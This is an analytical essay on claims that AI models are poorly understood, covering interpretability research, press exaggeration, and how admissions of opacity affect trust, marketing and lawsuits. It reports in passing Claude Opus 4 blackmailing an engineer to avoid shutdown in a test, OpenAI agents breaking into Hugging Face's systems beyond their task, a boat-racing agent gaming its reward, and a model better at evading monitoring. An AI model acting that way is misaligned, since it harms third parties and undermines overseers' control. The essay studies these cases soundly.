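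Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was blunter. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad* quotes him telling Wired in 2019 that we really don't know how neural networks work. Hinton worked for Google at the time, but the remark did not obviously promote its products. It was true of large networks then and remains largely true, but it is too broad if it covers every network, since researchers have explained almost everything that some small ones do. Xataka's article is about language models, but Hinton made the remark three years before ChatGPT existed.

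The most influential admission is probably Dario Amodei's. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". When a model summarises a financial document, he wrote, researchers can't say "at a specific or precise level" why it chose certain words or made a mistake.

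This is right about most answers, and Amodei gave some idea of how much is unknown. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but suspected that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, it had found about 3% of them. One part of the essay may be out of date. Amodei wrote that the vast majority of neurons in language models had looked like incoherent mixtures of concepts, which Cammarata now disputes. Even if Cammarata is right, Amodei's main statement holds, because labels for neurons are only part of an explanation.

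Amodei wrote openly that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage", especially in industries that need to explain their decisions, and that it was investing in interpretability start-ups. He also supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and rules that would make companies disclose their safety practices, but thought it was too early to require them by law to examine their models' insides. Anthropic could benefit from all of these policies, which is a reason to check Amodei's evidence, but his statement about ignorance matches what researchers at rival companies say.

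### The target for 2027

In the essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. People sometimes confuse this goal with a forecast elsewhere in the essay. Amodei said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models, which he called an "MRI for AI". The company's goal was more ambitious than its chief executive's forecast, and it was not a prediction that neural networks would stop being opaque by 2027.

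It will be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met the target. The essay doesn't define "reliably", list the problems or specify whether "by 2027" means the beginning or the end of the year. If auditors found 90 of 100 faults that their colleagues had planted in a model, that would be impressive, but all 100 would be faults that somebody had thought of. Nobody can calculate what share of all problems the auditors detect without knowing how many they have missed.

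Some evidence from 2025 was encouraging. In one exercise, an Anthropic team deliberately gave a model a fault and challenged other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some of them using interpretability tools. Evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. In Anthropic's test of natural language autoencoders, the automated auditor found the model's hidden motive at most 15% of the time, which is far from "reliably". That was a single difficult test, so the figure is not an estimate for all problems.

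Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment, also wrote on 1 September 2026 that auditing models was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability. The Axios column *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his post. If those techniques still have to be developed, the target is unlikely to be met by the start of 2027. Meeting it by the end of the year would take much faster progress than Anthropic has published so far.

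### "Unknowable" models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The next day, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI models are becoming unknowable* that the model performed better than earlier ones but was also better at avoiding monitoring. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had told reporters that models' thoughts would keep getting harder to monitor. OpenAI said that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that the company had not intended this. It disputed a report in The Information that a new technique might have made the model's thinking less transparent.

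All of this concerns the reasoning that a model writes down. OpenAI can still read all of Astra's weights and record every activation, as it could with earlier models. "Unknowable" suggests opacity in principle, but the article's evidence is about a useful source of information becoming less useful. That is worrying, and "harder to monitor", a phrase the article itself uses, would have been an accurate headline. But "unknowable" is more striking, and a news site has to compete for readers.

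In a column published the same morning, VandeHei and Allen made a larger claim, that the people who build these systems admit they "can't fully control their AI because they don't fully understand it". Their evidence includes a post by Altman saying that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". Altman was writing about what very capable AI will do to the world. Engineers understood car engines long before anyone understood what cars would do to cities, so not knowing a technology's consequences is no evidence that people don't understand how it works.

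The word "because" is also doubtful. Better understanding would surely help developers control their models, but it would not be enough, since someone who finds the cause of a fault may still not know how to fix it.

The column also describes a case in which people learned a good deal about why AI agents misbehaved. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to solve a coding benchmark broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Investigators read one agent's written reasoning, which noted that the break-in was outside the intended scope, but also that the task was impossible and that other agents were doing the same. Such text may not reflect an agent's actual reasoning, but it gave the investigators a plausible motive without requiring them to examine any weights. Their difficulty was the quantity of evidence, which forced them to leave much of the analysis to AI agents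 that they described as often unreliable.

### "We know how LLMs work"

Some critics of the industry deny that AI is a mystery at all. Salvaggio (2025) wrote in *The Black Box Myth*, published by Tech Policy Press in June: "We know how LLMs work: they associate words in a vast vector space". Salvaggio was responding to news reports about a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. The testers had given the model emails suggesting that the engineer was having an affair, and left it only two options, blackmail or accepting the shutdown. It blackmailed the engineer in 84% of its replies. Salvaggio concludes that the prompt explains this better than any hidden moral reasoning would.

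This correction is useful because someone who wants to know why blackmail came up at all can find much of the answer in the prompt, without examining the model's internals. But the prompt doesn't explain why Claude Opus 4 blackmailed so often, when another model might have complied with the shutdown. The claim that language models associate words is also too general to explain any particular answer, since it is true both of a model that links Dallas to Texas and then Texas to Austin and of one that has memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

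Salvaggio concedes that nobody can say how specific correlations arise from vast training data, so he does not claim complete understanding. His article's opening claim is true of the general design of language models, and Altman's company understands how AI works in the same sense. Salvaggio isn't selling a model, but he is arguing against what he sees as the industry's myth-making.

### Andreessen Horowitz says the problem is solved

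In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent the president of the United States a statement about AI policy, and it later submitted similar evidence to the British Parliament. The firm wrote that supporters of safety guidelines often mention the black-box nature of AI, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" (quoted in If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*). Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, made the same claim at a forum in the US Senate.

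The firm's claim that advancements had solved the opacity of AI models is false in any sense of "understand" that matters to regulators. The firm did not identify the advancements. One of the best-known results of that year, by Bricken and colleagues, concerned a language model with 512 neurons. The statement also said that the solution ensured the integrity of open-source models, so its drafters may have been thinking that anyone can inspect a model whose weights are public. Publishing the weights removes secrecy, but it does not explain how the model works.

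Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that "Almost any researcher in machine learning should have known that this statement was false". Casado conceded, when pressed, that it wasn't true. Other signatories of the statement to the president included Yann LeCun (then the head of AI research at Meta), the economist Tyler Cowen and the programmer John Carmack. Carmack later said that he hadn't proofread the statement and that the sentence was "clearly incorrect", but that he didn't care much about the issue. According to the site, neither the firm nor the signatories are known to have tried to correct the record with either government.

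Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies. Safety rules could burden those companies, and the opacity of models is one argument for such rules. The site that documents the episode also has an interest, since its writers warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They answer the question in their title with "No", and write that interpretability has achieved less than a thousandth of the understanding that IBM's engineers had of the chess computer Deep Blue, in which every number had a known meaning. They say they haven't calculated this fraction.

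One of their examples shows that the problem was still far from solved a year later. In late 2024, many language models answered 9.11 when asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger. Researchers at the independent laboratory Transluce found that when Meta's Llama 3.1 8B made this mistake, several of its strongest activations were associated with dates, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the site, applauded at the demonstration because he had never before seen anyone trace a language model's mistake to an internal cause and remove it.

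### What Goodfire sells

Goodfire sells tools for looking inside models and changing them. Its business depends on customers believing both that AI is opaque and that this can be remedied, and the company has said both from the start. When it raised $50 million in April 2025, from investors including Anthropic, its chief executive, Eric Ho, said, "Nobody understands the mechanisms by which AI models fail". The same announcement, in SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025), promised that its platform, Ember, would provide "direct, programmable access" to a model's "internal thoughts". If customers had complete access of that kind, they could read off the mechanisms that Ho said nobody understood. The methods of the time could give users access to only some features, which they could adjust.

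An investor in the round, Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures, called AI models "notoriously nondeterministic black boxes". This combines two complaints, nondeterminism and opacity. A chatbot can answer the same question in different ways because the software picks each token partly at random, using probabilities that the model computes. A staircase lamp that also depended on a coin toss would be unpredictable, but anyone could understand it. Interpretability research does not remedy that kind of unpredictability.

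Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to Latent.Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026). Investors may be right about the company's worth even if nobody ever explains a whole model, because its methods can be useful without such an explanation. For example, the Japanese company Rakuten uses them to spot personal data in text before passing it to outside providers. One way to do this is with a probe, a small classifier that learns to tell from a model's activations whether, say, a phone number is present. A probe can work well without anyone knowing how the model recognises phone numbers. Latent.Space notes that classifiers trained directly on activations sometimes beat sparse autoencoders at such tasks, although the autoencoders are supposed to supply more understandable features.

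The company also wants to control what models learn. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model trained on mathematical solutions written in the style of a pirate. The model gets better at mathematics but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire breaks each adjustment of the weights into labelled parts, so that a developer could keep the improvement in mathematics and reject the pirate style. Simply deleting the part for pirate style fails because the model learns the style another way, but Goodfire says it has methods that avoid this.

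It describes similar work on false answers, in which a probe on an unchanging copy of the model helps to decide what to reward during training. The probe still detected false answers after training on billions of tokens, which answers a common worry that models would learn to fool it. This is a more modest claim than saying we can read a model's thoughts. The essay says that current techniques "can shape relatively simple behaviors", and that anything more complex is a long-term goal.

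Goodfire's leaders are similarly careful when they speak or write at length. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Ho rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box, but writes that interpretability is "not a solved science" and guesses that fewer than 150 people worldwide work on it full-time. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, the company's chief technology officer, predicts that researchers will need one kind of tool for the layers of neurons, which he already considers fairly tractable, another for attention, and a third for the internal state that the layers pass along.

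### How people received the October 2026 essay

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for Goodfire, Nick Cammarata claims that "We can now understand most neurons in models up to trillions of parameters". This can be true only if "understand" means being able to name a neuron's main job. Cammarata acknowledges that the essay's larger hopes are uncertain, and calls the idea that reading a network's own parts might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative", but the title includes no such caveat.

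Some of the most enthusiastic responses came from OpenAI employees. Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball saying the day might be "one of the most important single days in deep learning history". A colleague who posts as roon wrote that it might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history, and that researchers could start to make alignment a normal science.

Ball was much more cautious in a longer piece, Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*. He wrote that interpretability is "very far from being solved" and that Cammarata may well be wrong, either about the finding or about what it means. This is consistent with his post, since a discovery can be historic if it holds up and still leave most of the work to do. But someone who read only the post would get a very different impression of what Ball thinks.

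Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. Evžen Wybitul described a social media feed split evenly between OpenAI staff from outside the field, who treated the essay as a kind of second coming, and interpretability researchers, including OpenAI's Leo Gao, who thought it was fine. This was only one person's feed, but the description is consistent with Nanda's judgement that the essay did not much change the big picture.

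The specialists' view deserves more weight on how new the findings are, because they know the earlier work. They may also be slow to give up an idea on which they have built their methods, although Cammarata had helped develop that idea too. Commercial interests don't clearly divide the two camps, since good news about interpretability benefits Goodfire but also any company that wants to show that its models can be made safe. Mowshowitz took a middle view, that the essay was an important advance but not a sign that interpretability would soon be solved.

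In the general press, headlines were often more confident than the articles. Xataka's headline says a scientist believes he is about to solve the problem of understanding AI, but the article describes an ambitious hypothesis and says Cammarata doesn't claim a definitive solution. The IBTimes UK headline, which begins *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, adds that Cammarata "helped prove" AI was a tangled black box. He had helped propose and popularize that idea, which nobody had proved.

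A Romanian version differs most from the original. The headline of Știrile ProTV's *Cea mai nouă teorie despre „neuronii” IA influențează temerile* links the theory to fears that AI could destroy humanity, and quotes a "researcher" who finds it hard to overstate. The article, based on a Business Insider report, identifies the speaker as Andrew Curran, an AI analyst who had posted on X. Curran said only that it was hard to overstate how big the discovery *could* be.

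### Five questions to ask

A reader can test statements like these without special knowledge of neural networks. Ho's "Nobody understands the mechanisms by which AI models fail" is a good one to practise on, because it sounds like something everyone in the field would accept.

1. *Which model is it about?* Ho's sentence covers all AI models. These include the staircase network and the ten-parameter network whose rare failures ARC calculated from its weights.
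2. *Which behaviour?* It covers every kind of failure, from a wrong sum to blackmail. Researchers may understand one and not another.
3. *Opaque to whom?* "Nobody" includes the developers. If only customers are in the dark, the company may be able to enlighten them.
4. *What is the obstacle?* It could be secrecy, lack of expertise, lack of discovery, human limits or computational limits. Ho's company was raising money to find the mechanisms, so he evidently meant that nobody had discovered them yet, not that nobody could.
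5. *What is the evidence?* A demonstration on a named model is better than an expert's impression, and it is better still if the researchers changed something inside the model and the behaviour changed as they had predicted.

Taken literally, the sentence was already false when Ho said it, because Transluce had found and removed a cause of the mistake about 9.11. A version that would pass all five questions is that, for most failures of large language models, not even the developers have found the mechanism yet. Andreessen Horowitz's sentence cannot be corrected in the same way. It names no model, behaviour or result, so officials had reason to doubt it before any researcher objected.

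## How claims of mystery affect fear, trust and sales

Whether AI is a mystery is a separate question from why people say it is and how saying so affects listeners. The effect of such a claim also does not establish the speaker's motive, since a sincere warning can increase sales and a cynical one can end up as evidence in court. Yet if mystery makes a product more attractive, commentators often conclude that companies talk about it in order to sell.

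### Magic as praise and as criticism

In the 1960s the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus insulted AI research by comparing it to alchemy. Campolo and Crawford (2020) show in *Enchanted Determinism* that leading researchers have returned to this kind of language, for various reasons. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called deep learning "still a kind of magic" because nobody could fully explain why it works so well on images and speech. Ali Rahimi and François Chollet, both then at Google, spoke of "alchemy" and "magic spells" to criticise how their own field worked. Although Google sells AI, these remarks are unlikely to have been meant as advertising.

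Campolo and Crawford call it "enchanted determinism" when people say that deep learning is beyond present scientific knowledge yet gives unprecedented access to people's identities, emotions and character. People talk this way when a system succeeds, at least by its makers' own measures, whereas ordinary hype covers up a product's failures. Because critics and independent scientists do it too, Campolo and Crawford write that such talk is "not reducible to marketing hype".

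One of Campolo and Crawford's examples is a network, also discussed by Sullivan, that predicts sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Given a single photograph, it was right for 81% of men and 71% of women, compared with 61% and 54% for human judges. Its makers found this accuracy hard to explain, but concluded that faces contain more information about orientation than the human brain can perceive or interpret. Campolo and Crawford object that accuracy had taken the place of an explanation.

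Another example is the program AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves that astonished experts. A reporter for Wired credited machines with "moments of genius". Campolo and Crawford reply that AlphaGo was doing mathematical optimisation on a huge scale, which is true but doesn't explain why it chose a particular move. They also write that it analysed every possible move, but it used neural networks to pick out a few promising ones.

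In their view, such talk shields the makers of these systems, who can ask "how could we have known?" when something goes wrong. Their evidence shows that people talk this way, but not that listeners then blame companies less. Longo and Kudina suggest this might happen because, if people believe that everything politically important is hidden inside a black box, those who can't open it seem to have no say. Longo and Kudina reject that conclusion because people can judge and resist an algorithm from outside. Some drivers, for example, have found ways to exploit Uber's surge pricing without seeing the code.

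### The charge that warnings are advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, popularised the term "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay to describe criticism that accepts a seller's claims about a technology's power but turns the promised benefits into dangers. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the idea to AI and suggests that predictions of ruin often come from people who are selling something. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who expect AI to save or end the world exaggerate its power and distract the public from harm it already does.

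A frightening claim about AI could work as advertising and still be true. An investor may reason that software powerful enough to end civilisation can also handle customer complaints. The charge that such claims are just advertising is strongest when the power is imaginary, and it became harder to sustain after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

Power and opacity are also different selling points. Engineers not knowing what holds a lift up would not make it more appealing. Such ignorance becomes attractive only when it accompanies impressive results, as in the cases Campolo and Crawford describe.

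### A creature in the dark

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, gave the best-known recent speech on AI as a mystery at a conference in Berkeley. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalls that as a child he was afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, then turned on the light and saw a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He added that developers were growing powerful systems "that we do not fully understand".

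"Creature" suggests something alive, but Clark told the audience afterwards that his argument didn't depend on whether AI is conscious. He was afraid because something very complex was happening inside these systems that nobody could fully explain or predict. His example was that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes acted as though it knew it was a tool. Clark could have made this argument without the word "creature", which mostly makes it more alarming.

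His other main example involves little mystery. In 2016 Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, wrote about an AI agent they had trained to play a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, the boat went round in circles, hitting the same high-scoring target and repeatedly catching fire. Anyone who knew that the agent was rewarded for points could explain this. The fault was a badly chosen goal, and a completely transparent program could pursue a bad goal just as persistently.

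Clark published the speech on 13 October 2025. The next day, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when a company or industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's, for example by making rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. He also had an interest in the matter, since he is a venture capitalist (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

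The speech itself does little to support the charge. Clark urged the public to force AI companies, including his own, to share data on jobs, monitor harm to users' mental health and publish details about misaligned systems. Anthropic had also endorsed SB 53, a Californian transparency law whose heaviest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a level few start-ups come near.

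Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concludes that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also reports an objection from the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's employees are worried but thinks the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem. Shapira says that by building AI itself, Anthropic makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build it.

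Amodei had used opacity more directly in a commercial dispute that summer. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, reports that Amodei called open source a "red herring" because language models are fundamentally opaque. Nvidia, whose customers include many open-source developers, accused him of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source". Published weights let outsiders study a model, though Amodei was right that they don't explain it. His argument also favours Anthropic's policy of keeping its weights private.

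### What each motive predicts

We can't observe executives' motives, but different motives should lead them to say different things at different times.

| Possible motive | What we would expect | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Attracting customers | Advertisements feature mystery, and people with no product to sell mention it less | Mostly not: product launches stress ability and safety, and outside researchers also call models poorly understood |
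| Obtaining favourable rules | Companies cite opacity in support of rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves | Mixed: Amodei cited it against open source, but Anthropic backed rules aimed at large developers |
| Avoiding blame | Companies plead ignorance when something goes wrong | Sometimes: OpenAI said that it could not correct a false date of birth |
| Reporting what they know | Rivals and outsiders agree, and companies keep saying it when it costs them | Largely, although denying the problem can be costly too |

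OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 fits more than one row. *AI creators race to understand their creations* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI billed Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", which promises quality rather than mystery. In his preview post, however, Altman combined his remark about not understanding the consequences with the claim that AI was becoming extremely capable, a combination that would suit a marketing campaign.

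The claim that nobody fully understands large models did not start with salespeople. Campolo and Crawford quote dry admissions of the same gap from technical papers published in 2017. In VandeHei and Allen's column, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also describes models as grown. Safety organisations have an interest in the claim too, since donors are more likely to fund work on a serious problem. But university scientists, safety researchers and competing companies are unlikely to all benefit from the same false story.

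People who defend the companies' sincerity often point out that admitting ignorance gives customers a reason to hesitate and opponents something to quote. This is reasonable evidence, but weaker than it looks, because reassuring people can also hurt a company, and a cautious lawyer might well advise it to admit what it doesn't know. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 for allegedly marketing ChatGPT as safe while it gave users dangerous advice, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes similar claims that eight more states brought on 14 October.

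Companies that sell shares have another reason to disclose risks, since investors may sue if a company hides them. In a filing to the US securities regulator on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). Such a statement would not appear in an advertisement, but it could protect the company if shareholders later complained that they had not been warned.

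Commercial circumstances can also affect which warnings executives repeat. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amodei and Altman have both softened their public message about AI as their companies prepare to sell shares. Amodei toned down a prediction that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs. The most likely explanation of the whole record is that the ignorance is real, and that companies' interests influence when and how dramatically they mention it.

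### Why a doctor seems easier to understand

Experiments on medical AI suggest that its mystery can make people reluctant to use it. In 2021 Romain Cadario, Chiara Longoni and Carey Morewedge published five preregistered experiments with 2,699 participants, along with a field study. In one experiment, people rated how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm would identify skin cancer. They then explained the process and rated their understanding again. The ratings fell more for the doctor than for the algorithm, so people had been more overconfident about understanding human judgement.

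In the other experiments, participants felt they understood a doctor's decisions better than an algorithm's, and this made them more reluctant to use the algorithm. A brief explanation of how the algorithm worked made them more willing. Explanations also helped in the field study, which tested Google advertisements for an app that checks for skin cancer and had a sample of 14,013.

*The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI* offers a reason for the difference. People assume that others think much as they do, so they project their own reasoning onto a doctor. They are less likely to do this with an algorithm because it seems less like them. Their sense of understanding the doctor is therefore partly an illusion, as with the shoppers who could not say why they had chosen a pair of stockings.

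These results are encouraging for a hospital that wants patients to accept a good system, but they also show how easily a seller could exploit people. The explanations made participants feel they understood more without teaching them anything about a network's weights. A simple but unfaithful explanation might have worked just as well.

Doctors interviewed for *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* were especially interested in an AI system's reasoning when it disagreed with their own assessment. One said they would at first be sceptical of a system that simply gave a diagnosis completely different from theirs.

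Showing people how a model works does not always change how much they rely on it. In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked about 3,800 participants to estimate the prices of New York flats. Each participant had help from a statistical model, which gave the same predictions whether its formula was shown or hidden. People who saw a simple formula were better at anticipating the model's predictions, but they didn't follow them more closely. They were also worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake, perhaps because they had too much information. Mystery may therefore discourage people from choosing a system without making them more careful once they use it.

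### Why knowing less can make AI more attractive

For some uses, people with lower AI literacy, meaning less knowledge of how AI works, are typically more willing to use it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found this in data from many countries and in six further studies, reported in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. They also ran four surveys, which showed that people expect the opposite.

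This was surprising partly because, as Tully and colleagues acknowledge, earlier research had mostly found "algorithm aversion", a preference for human over algorithmic decisions. They found that people who knew less about AI were more likely to see it as magical, and that this explained their greater interest in it. Beliefs about AI's capabilities or ethics did not explain the link. In an article for The Next Web (2025), the researchers add that the link is strongest for tasks that people associate with human qualities. For example, a heartfelt message from a chatbot seems more magical to someone who doesn't know how training data and algorithms could produce it.

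The international data came from a survey of 19,504 adults in 28 countries in late 2021, according to the marketing site Science Says. ChatGPT did not yet exist, so many respondents had probably never talked to a capable chatbot. Countries also differ in income, education and the quality of the services AI might replace, and the survey can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of knowing about AI.

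The researchers suggest that companies might benefit from targeting people with lower AI literacy. In the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), they write that "maintaining an aura of magic" could help adoption. Science Says turns this into advice for marketers and proposes the slogan "Unleash the magic of AI in content creation". The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) warns that such language may lead buyers to overestimate what AI can do. Stephanie Tully likewise argues that consumers need to know enough about AI to recognise its limitations.

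A marketer who follows this advice is clearly using mystery to sell. But "magic" is a different claim from "our engineers can't explain it", because a conjuror knows how the trick works even though the audience doesn't. Tully and colleagues studied people who lack expertise, not how people react to hearing that experts don't know how the technology works either.

### Fear and appeal together

A lack of understanding made people avoid AI in the medical experiments and want it in the literacy studies. Both findings can be true because someone can know little about AI without feeling that they don't understand it. Cadario and colleagues asked whether people *felt* that they understood a decision, while Tully and colleagues measured how much people knew about AI in general.

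The effect of mystery also depends on the task. A patient with a suspicious mole may have to decide on surgery, and has good reason to want to know how the system reached its diagnosis. A person who asks for a birthday poem can judge it by reading it. Mystery could make the diagnosis harder to accept but add to the pleasure of the poem.

People can fear AI and still want to use it, because the fear and the wish concern different things. In research that Futurism describes, students with lower AI literacy were more worried about AI's ethics and its effect on humanity, yet more willing to use it for their assignments. This is not irrational, because using AI for one essay makes almost no difference to humanity's future but can save the student a lot of time. A company could therefore frighten the public without losing many customers.

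Averages can hide such effects. Suppose 100 people hear that nobody fully understands a new chatbot, and 20 become more eager to try it while another 20 become less eager by the same amount. Average interest doesn't change, although the statement affected 40 people.

A direct experiment would give everyone the same chatbot but randomly vary whether they read that its makers can explain its answers. It would separately measure fear, willingness to pay and support for regulation, for both trivial and serious tasks. The medical and literacy studies did not test statements like Altman's or Clark's in this way, so they are only indirect evidence of how such statements affect the public.

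### Admissions as evidence

It is easier to see what happens to these statements in politics and the courts, because opponents quote them. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their current best models. In a passage that Athrappully quotes, the plaintiffs refer to "AI systems they do not understand and cannot control". Clark's phrase was "do not fully understand". The plaintiffs make this weaker claim elsewhere, but a reader who sees only the quoted passage might think that the companies understand nothing about their systems.

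The case depends more on control than on understanding. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the plaintiffs say the companies know "there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". They allege that the companies have broken California's law on unfair business practices by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computers. A company could do both even if it fully understood its systems. Executives' warnings matter because they help show that the companies knew about the danger, and courts generally accept a party's own words as evidence against it.

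The plaintiffs mostly quote warnings about danger rather than opacity. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* mentions Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that things go "really, really badly", and Elon Musk's 2023 remark that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". The complaint also uses Altman's 2015 statement that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. He went on to say that there would be great companies in the meantime, and the friendly audience was amused.

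The lawsuit also tests Campolo and Crawford's idea that mystery protects companies from blame. The plaintiffs treat a lack of understanding as a reason to hold companies responsible. According to Athrappully, they also cite a California law that bars AI developers from using the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A developer may still argue that nobody could have foreseen a particular harm, so the law does not remove the protection entirely.

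Companies' reassuring statements can also be used against them. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in Hawaii says he wants to hold the company to safety standards it has publicly endorsed. In September 2026 Florida asked the judge in its case to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

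Legislators also quote executives, and sometimes change the meaning. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Other officials are more cautious. A background paper for a California State Assembly hearing reports that many developers and scientists claim superhuman AI is imminent, but describes the risks of the most advanced models as "speculative and remote" for now.

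A warning also does not reliably win a company sympathy. After several AI companies warned in August 2026 of cyberattacks on hospitals and water systems, JB Branch of Public Citizen accused them of resisting regulation and then crying for help when faced with "the dangers they helped create".

### Amodei on trust

That same month, Amodei answered the complaint that he had made the public afraid of AI. The investor Gavin Baker had criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Sacks had repeated the charge of regulatory capture, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). In a post on X, Amodei agreed that the public has a negative view of AI but called this "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He wrote that ordinary people suspect companies and governments are always looking for new ways to take advantage of them.

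Amodei thinks advertising won't help, because people would dismiss an advertisement promising that AI will cure cancer, but "actually curing cancer" would convince them. He concedes that AI companies, including his own, have not yet delivered on their big promises. Until they do, he argues, being honest about the risks damages a company's credibility no more than ignoring them, and may damage it less.

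This is plausible, though also convenient for an executive whom critics blame for the gloom. Experiments on advertising have found that sellers who admit a drawback tend to seem more credible. But those drawbacks are usually things like a high price or a limited choice of colours, so the results may not carry over to a product whose maker says it could cause a catastrophe.

Distrust also affects how people interpret a company's admission that it doesn't fully understand its model. A suspicious listener can't tell whether nobody has found the explanation or the company is hiding it. Anthropic and its competitors could make such admissions easier to believe by publishing more of what they do know, such as where their training data came from and how their models performed in risk tests.
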